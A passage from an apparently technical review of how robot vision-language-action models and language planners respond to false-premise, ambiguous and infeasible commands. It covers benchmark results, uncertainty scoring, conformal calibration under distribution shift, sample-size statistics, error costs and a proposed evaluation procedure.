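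Target approach is more convincing, because a motionless arm scores zero. In a quarter of each model's qualified failures, the hand covered about 90% or more of its usual approach. Action suppression also gives an upper bound on how often the robots declined outright. A run in which the robot never moved would score 100%, and no run can score below zero, so π0's average of 13.3% means its arm stayed still in at most 13.3% of its qualified failures. For OpenVLA, the limit is 37%. The true shares are probably lower, since an arm that misses its grasp and then hovers also moves less on average.

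A pair qualifies based on a single successful run of the valid task, and some models would sometimes fail if they repeated that task. Part of OpenVLA's failure rate may therefore be unrelated to the false premise. This matters much less for VLA-JEPA, which succeeded on 99% of valid tasks but failed in 30.5% of qualified pairs. Repeating each valid run would give a baseline failure rate for the other models.

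Contradictions within the command reduced completion the least. Averaged over the eight models, the robots completed the original goal in 69.9% of these cases, compared with 64.3% for missing objects, about 51% for false locations and about 47% for physically impossible actions. π0.5 completed it in 93.8% of the self-contradictory cases, almost as often as when the command was valid (95.0%). Average action suppression was between 10.6% and 12.7% in all four families, so the lower completion rates don't mean that the robots stopped.

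LIBERO may explain some of this behaviour. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that its task groups differ in how much the instruction matters. In the Goal group, one scene allows ten tasks and only the instruction identifies the right one. In the Spatial group, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start, so a model can learn to succeed without using the instruction. In the Object group, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 97% to 100% of attempts when the instruction was unreadable. Training on such tasks does little to teach a model to detect a false premise. Hou and colleagues report results by type of conflict but not by task group, so it is unclear how much of the persistence would remain in tasks that depend on the instruction.

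### Robots that do some other task

A robot can also fail the original task by doing something else. If the arm moves to a bowl when the command was for a milk carton, ConflictVLA-Bench records a failure with low target approach, which looks like disengagement.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) check for this by testing after every step whether the robot has completed any of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal kitchen. They run every instruction from the same 200 starting states with the same random seeds. They count a robot as not having started only if it completes no task, touches nothing and moves its hand less than 5 cm.

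None of the six models tested stayed still in any run with an empty instruction. Five completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of these runs, but rarely the one LIBERO had set up the scene for. Two versions of GR00T N1.7 also received commands such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". They started moving in all 400 runs and completed some task in 61% and 73% of them.

When Jang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a valid one for another task in the kitchen, robots using the same two models did the new task in 92% and 96% of runs. So the instruction affects which task the robots do, but has no visible effect on whether they start one. ConflictVLA-Bench would be more informative if it also recorded which other goals the robot completed.

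### The cost of a premise-checking prompt

Hou and colleagues also added a prompt that told the model to check the command's premises and refrain from acting if they conflicted. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original goal under conflict less often, by 20.8 percentage points, which would look like progress in a test with only invalid commands. But its success rate on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points, from 83.4% to 44.6%. For OpenVLA, the two rates fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points, respectively.

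The prompt didn't make either model more selective. With and without it, the completion rate under conflict was 54% of the success rate on valid tasks for π0-FAST and 29% for OpenVLA. With the prompt, each model's two rates fell by about the same proportion. Across all eight models and four process measures, 15 of 32 changes were in the intended direction, about what chance would produce.

Jang and colleagues got a similar result when they put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. None of their six models stayed still. SmolVLA's success on valid tasks fell from 75.5% to 1.0%, while π0.5's didn't change. In RoboAbstention, by contrast, longer prompts raised written abstention to about 90%. A planner that writes its answer can follow such a prompt directly, but a model trained only to turn instructions into movements may treat the extra words as part of the task.

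### Training a model to reject commands

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a model that can reply in words before it moves. The model, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), builds on the LLARVA model and learns from valid and invalid commands in RLBench, another robot simulator. If asked to close a blue safe when the scene contains only a jar, it should say that it can't see a safe and ask whether the person means the jar. If asked to "open the top elephant", it should say that there is no elephant and stop.

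The tests covered nine tasks with 25 episodes each. IVA detected all the plausible false premises, such as the safe example, and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones. The paper's text gives 97.78% for the absurd ones, but that is the average for both types. The original model detected none, which is unsurprising because it was not trained to reject commands. The abstract in the conference record for *Do What?* gives the improvement in detection as 58.89%, while the full paper's abstract gives 97.56%. The results for individual tasks support a figure close to 97.56%.

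On valid commands, IVA succeeded in 96 of 225 episodes (42.7%), compared with 87 (38.7%) for the original model. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a large cost. (Hsieh and colleagues call it a "slight drop", though the figure rose.)

These results don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't distinguish valid commands that IVA wrongly rejected from those it accepted but failed to carry out. In the jar-closing task, IVA rejected every invalid command and succeeded on none of the valid ones, which are the same results a robot would get by rejecting everything. The evidence is much better for sliding a block, where IVA also rejected every invalid command but succeeded on 92% of valid ones, so it wrongly rejected at most 8%.

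IVA may also have learned which words appear together in valid commands. Among the nine tasks, only the jar task involves closing something, so a model could reject "close the blue safe" without looking at the image. A stricter test would use that command in two scenes, one with an open safe and one without, and require the robot to accept it only in the first.

Jang and colleagues found this kind of superficial learning in GR00T N1.7. They replaced 15% of the training instructions with empty, vague or random text and trained the model not to move in response. Afterwards, the robot completed no task in 1,800 runs with such inputs, and success on valid tasks stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. But when a normal-looking command named an object missing from the scene, the robot started moving every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs.

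A robot may stop unsafely. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a forbidden task, then gave control to another that had learned not to do it. Some of the models that took over left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. ConflictVLA-Bench's action suppression measure would not detect this because it does not include the gripper.

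Liu and colleagues instead trained a model to keep holding the object while continuing to practise permitted tasks. After the handover, the rate at which the robot completed forbidden tasks fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and it had no recorded drops of the object. They also tried training without the permitted tasks in two task groups. There, the robot almost never completed a forbidden task, but it never completed a permitted one. The method suppresses tasks that developers choose in advance, so it doesn't teach a robot to recognise a false premise.

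### Using the pairs to test an uncertainty score

The command pairs from Hou and colleagues could be used to test an uncertainty method, though their study didn't test one. Both runs in a pair begin with the same image and arm position, so any difference in a score computed before the first movement must come from the wording of the command or random variation in the model. Researchers could report how often the invalid command gets the higher uncertainty score, then set a threshold for stopping the robot and measure its effect on both kinds of command. Suppose a threshold stopped VLA-JEPA on 60% of invalid commands and 10% of valid ones, at the same rates whether or not it would have completed the original goal. Completion of the original goal under invalid commands would fall from 69% to about 28%, and success on valid commands would fall from 99% to about 89%.

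Jang and colleagues tested a simple score of this kind, using a gate that compares the first movements the model generates for the actual instruction with those it generates for an empty one. If the difference is no larger than the model's ordinary random variation, the robot holds still. For five of the six models, the gate kept the robot still on at least 96% of runs with empty, vague or nonsense instructions and wrongly stopped it on at most 5% of valid runs. With π0.5, the gate stopped 22% of valid runs and let through 34% of nonsense ones. Jang and colleagues report that none of their methods prevented the robot from starting on commands it couldn't carry out. This weakness is predictable for the gate, because an impossible command that makes the model choose a particular task also changes its first movements.

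Scores that measure unfamiliarity are another candidate. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) compares SmolVLA's internal representation of a new situation with those from its training examples. The comparison can use the representation of the instruction alone or of the instruction combined with the images. The combined version seems more suitable for false premises, since the words in "pick up the white bowl" are all familiar and the problem is that they don't match the scene. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) also found a combined representation the most reliable basis for deciding whether to act, reason further or stop.

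Keller and colleagues note that unfamiliar instructions don't necessarily lead to failure, so a fair test would add a reworded valid command to each pair. If "set the wine bottle on the rack" scores as high as the request for a missing milk carton, the new wording is probably raising the score.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) already uses calibrated abstention with vision-language-action models in LIBERO. Its method reduced the rate of safety violations from 8.6% to 3.1% while letting the robot act in 80% of cases. Violations can happen under valid commands, so this result doesn't show whether the method would stop a robot given an invalid one. ConflictVLA-Bench could test that, but it contains no ambiguous commands, so it couldn't test whether the robot asks a question when it should.

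## Sample sizes, error costs and transfer to new settings

CLARA labelled 16 of the 18 handover commands correctly, or 89%. Another 18 commands of the same kinds would probably have given a different figure, and a *confidence interval* indicates how different. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of commands, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For CLARA, the interval is 67% to 97%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about one command in thirty to one in three. For Inner Monologue, which labeled 13 commands correctly, the interval is 49% to 88%.

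Small samples are common in robotics. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot arms are often limited to 10 to 60 trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per robot. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 attempts per task to resolve differences of less than 10 percentage points. For a single task, 100 attempts are too few, because a test with 100 attempts per robot would detect the difference between 60% and 70% only about a third of the time.

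A count of zero errors also has a margin. If a robot wrongly carries out none of n infeasible commands, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a planner makes no errors on 300 infeasible commands, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 1%. A household that gives one infeasible command a day could still see three or four wrong attempts a year. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 commands without an error. CLARA made no errors on six infeasible handover commands, which is compatible with an error rate as high as 39%.

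These formulas assume independent results, and commands from the same scene often succeed or fail together. If each scene has m commands and their results have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose 300 infeasible commands come from 15 scenes, with 20 in each, and the correlation r between outcomes in the same scene is 0.1. The commands then provide only about as much information as 103 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate after zero observed errors rises from 1% to about 3%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) warns of similar dependence when industrial robots do several jobs in one run, since each job starts from the state the last one left. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) advises counting objects instead of trials.

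### Comparing two methods on the same commands

When two methods receive the same commands, the comparison depends on the commands that only one of them gets right. Suppose method A is right on 170 of 200 commands and method B on 160. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Result | Methods mostly agree | Methods often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 158 | 140 |
| Only A right | 12 | 30 |
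| Only B right | 2 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 28 | 10 |
| p-value | 0.013 | 0.20 |

McNemar's exact test treats each disagreement between the methods as a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the methods are equally good. A split of 12 to 2 in A's favor is good evidence for A, while 30 to 20 is weak evidence, even though each method's accuracy is the same in both cases. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each command, not just the totals.

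Park and colleagues give only total errors for the handover test. CLARA made two errors and Inner Monologue made five, so the commands that only one of them got wrong must split 3 to 0, 4 to 1 or 5 to 2 in CLARA's favor. The p-value is between 0.25 and 0.45, so CLARA's lead is not convincing under any of these splits. Against CLAM, which made eight errors, the p-value is between 0.03 and 0.11, so whether CLARA's lead is convincing depends on which commands each method got wrong.

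Testing a real robot is slow, and researchers may want to stop once the answer looks clear. Repeating an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces false discoveries much more than 5% of the time. Snyder and colleagues offer a test that allows early stopping. An evidence score starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the software multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

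The new method's result r₁, the old method's result r₀ and the weight ξ all lie between 0 and 1, and ξ depends only on earlier trials. Researchers can declare the new method better when the score reaches 20, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%. Ties leave the score unchanged. If ξ stays at 0.5, eight straight trials in which only the new method succeeds raise the score to 25.6.

On existing robot data, this method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size. It also accepts partial scores, so a researcher could score each decision by its cost, scaled between 0 and 1, instead of by success or failure.

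### How common each type of command is

Suppose 5% of a household's commands are infeasible, and a detector flags 90% of these and 10% of the feasible ones. Out of 1,000 commands, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 infeasible ones and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 feasible ones. Only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, are correct.

The same detector would look much better on SaGC, where about 37% of commands are infeasible and 84% of its warnings would be right. For half of its warnings to be right in the household, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to under 5%. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of infeasible commands in this way, so researchers should report both and let readers calculate how often warnings would be right in their own setting.

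There is little evidence about the right mix for a home. In the study by Wu and colleagues, about a third of people's questions lacked the information needed to answer them, but they were about videos, not commands to a robot.

### What each mistake costs

Some errors also matter more than others. The table gives illustrative penalties for each response and shows how many of 100 commands of each type each of two planners carries out, queries and declines.

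| Command | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cost of declining | Asking planner | Guessing planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 1 | 4 | 80, 18, 2 | 94, 5, 1 |
| Ambiguous | 5 | 0 | 2 | 20, 72, 8 | 60, 35, 5 |
| Infeasible | 3 | 1 | 0 | 20, 8, 72 | 2, 3, 95 |

Both planners respond correctly to 224 of the 300 commands. The next table gives their error costs per 100 commands for several mixes, along with those for a robot that always acts. In one row, acting on an ambiguous command costs only 1 point, as it might when the choice is between two cans of cola.

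| Clear, ambiguous, infeasible | Cost of acting on an ambiguous command | Asking planner | Guessing planner | Always acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5 | 70 | 109 | 267 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 5 | 42 | 54 | 90 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 1 | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 5 | 30 | 21 | 23 |

The asking planner is better when wrong guesses carry a high penalty and ambiguous commands are fairly common. Otherwise, the guessing planner is better. In the last row, the asking planner is worse than no uncertainty method, because the penalty for its needless questions is larger than the penalty for the mistakes it prevents. A benchmark with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear commands would hide this.

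Costs also determine the best threshold. If a command is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should ask when the chance that it is ambiguous exceeds

q / (q + w)

where q is the cost of a needless question and w is the cost of acting on an ambiguous command. With q at 1 and w at 5, the robot should ask above 17%. For the cola, where w is 1, it should ask above 50%, and for a fragile heirloom with w at 20, above 5%. If the robot already knows that a command is unclear, the costs in the table favour declining only when the chance that it is infeasible is above two thirds.

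These rules need probabilities that match how often each type occurs. CLARA's score isn't a probability, so a developer would have to test thresholds on labelled commands and pick the one whose errors do the least total harm. CLARA's own threshold doesn't account for how much harm a wrong action would do.

### New homes and new users

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) tests commands that differ from the calibration examples, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. Its system translates a robot command step by step into temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "never enter living room 1". Like KnowNo, it requests human input when several options remain plausible. The researchers calibrated it on delivery and transport commands, then tested it on those and on commands about communication, talking with people and exploration.

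| Target | Success, familiar commands | Success, new commands | New commands with at least one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 99% target, the system failed on 15.5% of the new commands instead of the intended 1%. It asked questions about far fewer commands than it got wrong, so it gave little warning of these failures. The researchers call this reasonable for such a severe shift, but a user who had chosen the 99% target would probably not consider it reasonable.

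The guarantee can also break under a smaller change, when one person labels the calibration commands and another uses the robot, because they may mean different things by the same words. *ConformalNL2LTL* counts this difference alone as a distribution shift. For example, "the container" may always mean the glass container to the user but not to the labeler.

Ren and colleagues expect that a robot could collect its calibration examples from its user at home. This would address the problem, but few people would want to label 400 commands. With 50 examples and an allowed error of 15%, coverage would fall below about 73% in the unluckiest 1% of calibration sets, compared with 81% for 400 examples.

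Another approach is *robust* conformal prediction, which enlarges the prediction sets enough to maintain coverage for every data distribution within a chosen distance of the original. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) combines it with synthetic data matched to a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density. There is no obvious quantity a home robot could observe to predict how a new user will phrase requests.

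Liang and colleagues tested milder shifts. The table gives their GPT-4 results in percent. KnowNo had a target of 85%, while Auto-CoT and introspective planning with direct prediction had none.

| Test set | KnowNo, success | KnowNo, help | Auto-CoT, success | Introspective, success | Introspective, exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard kitchen tasks | 83.0 | 72.0 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 94.5 |
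| Only clear commands | 95.0 | 36.5 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Only ambiguous commands | 93.5 | 85.5 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| New objects and instructions | 85.0 | 61.0 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 84.0 |
| Standard safety tasks | 84.5 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| Only safety-critical tasks | 83.0 | 78.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 |

KnowNo's success rate stayed near or above its target throughout. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded on 80% of tasks with new objects and instructions, but the sample was only 100 tasks, and the interval of 71% to 87% includes the target.

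These results offer only weak reassurance about a shift that makes commands harder. The standard kitchen tasks mix clear and ambiguous commands, so KnowNo's success rate there should fall between its rates on the separate sets of each type, at about 94%. It was only 83%, a gap too large to be chance. The commands in the separate sets must have been easier for KnowNo, or the procedure must have differed in some way.

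The safety-critical tasks were harder for some methods, since Auto-CoT's success fell by almost half. KnowNo's success hardly changed, but KnowNo often relied on the person to reject an unsafe option. Liang and colleagues didn't test introspective planning with conformal prediction on any of the shifted sets, so it is unknown whether better reasoning would preserve a calibrated target.

### Thresholds in a different environment

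CLARA's examples show that an uncertainty threshold may mean little outside the environment it was set for. Park and colleagues used a threshold of 1.24 for the cooking robot and 1.5 in the simulated household. The infeasible command "Clean the kitchen after cooking a meal with bacon and banana" scored 1.49 for the cooking robot. With the household threshold, the robot would have treated this command as clear and started work.

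The cooking robot's threshold of 1.24 wouldn't suit the other robots either. "Organize the desk" scored 0.93 for the cleaning robot and "Give a massage in the kitchen" scored 1.17 for the massage robot. Both commands would have passed as clear at 1.24, but CLARA flagged them as unclear, so the thresholds for these robots must have been lower.

Training on labelled commands doesn't remove the problem. BERT's accuracy on a type of robot missing from its training data ranged from 24.5% for the cooking robot, which is worse than guessing among three labels, to 45.5% for the massage robot.

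### Changing the model or its settings

A threshold can fail even if the home, the user and the model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and numerical precision of eight small open models. Developers often reduce precision (quantization) to save memory.

Suppose a planner gives the right action a probability of 0.25, a wrong one 0.60 and three others 0.05 each. With KnowNo's example threshold of 0.21, two actions remain, so the robot asks for help. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The wrong action's probability rises to 0.84 and the right one's falls to 0.15, so only the wrong action remains and the robot carries it out without asking.

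On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the models' coverage averaged 90.2%, against a target of 90%, when calibration used the same settings as the final test. When calibration used other settings, coverage averaged 63.9%, and the worst choice of settings gave 50.8%. The effect was much smaller on MobileActions, a dataset of commands for phone functions, where average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. That task is closer to a robot choosing an action, but neither result is enough to predict a particular planner's coverage.

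Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend stating which settings a guarantee assumes and testing any others that might occur. A developer who can't control the settings can calibrate under each one and use the most permissive threshold. This restored the target in nearly all their tests, but it produced larger sets, so a robot would ask more questions.

Replacing the model is a bigger change. The KnowNo and CLARA comparisons used models that are now several generations old, such as PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5. *GraphACM* and Derner's experiments test related scores on newer models, but their tasks and targets differ from CLARA's, so they don't show whether the original ranking of the five scores still holds.

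Repeating the original methods exactly is often impossible, because many current models don't return token probabilities:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't, according to a developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.
- OpenAI's documentation, *Create chat completion*, warns that supported settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error that GPT-5 models return, which rules out token probabilities for reasoning models.
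- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did return them with reasoning switched off, as another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, but not when the developer also required a fixed output format.
- Open-weight models are the safest choice, since a developer who runs the model can read its probabilities directly. Even then, a reasoning step can get in the way, as it did with Gemma 4 in Derner's tests.

Switching reasoning off changes the planner, so a score measured with reasoning off may not apply to the deployed robot. The restriction on output formats is also a problem, because robot software usually needs instructions in a fixed format. Developers can instead sample repeated answers and use their frequencies, but they then have to recalibrate, because a threshold set for probabilities doesn't apply to frequencies.

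### A test procedure

The following procedure covers all three types of command and takes about 900 test commands.

1. Write down the robot's abilities, the rule for each label and the cost of each mistake before running any method. Decide in particular whether a robot may choose freely when the person is unlikely to care.
2. Build 300 test scenes with one command of each type. If the counter holds regular and decaf coffee, "bring me the decaf" is clear, "bring me the coffee" is ambiguous and "bring me the green tea" is infeasible. Reuse the wordings in scenes where their labels change, so that a method can't succeed from the words alone.
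3. Have at least two people label every command independently, without seeing any method's output. Report disputed commands separately instead of discarding them.
4. Set thresholds on other scenes, using the exact model version, prompt, temperature and precision that the robot will use. Then leave them unchanged.
5. Run every method on the same commands. Include robots that always act, always ask and always decline, as well as a planner that simply asks the model which response is right.
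6. Publish a table of responses by command type, with confidence intervals. With 300 commands of a type, an observed recall of 90% has an interval of 86% to 93%. Count empty prediction sets as stops, and check whether each question would obtain the missing information.
7. Calculate the average cost for several household mixes and several prices for a wrong action. A method that wins under only one combination is suitable only for homes like that.
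8. Compare methods with a paired test. When commands share a scene, resample whole scenes to get the interval for the difference in cost.
9. Repeat the test in a different home with different users, keeping the old thresholds. Report these results separately, and recalibrate after any change to the model or its settings.
10. Carry out a sample of the decisions on the real robot, including clear commands. The TRI LBM Team at Toyota Research Institute, whose practice *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes, uses 50 trials per task for each method and condition. It randomises the order of the methods and keeps the evaluators from knowing which one is running. Fifty trials can reveal a large problem with execution, but they can't confirm a low rate of dangerous mistakes.
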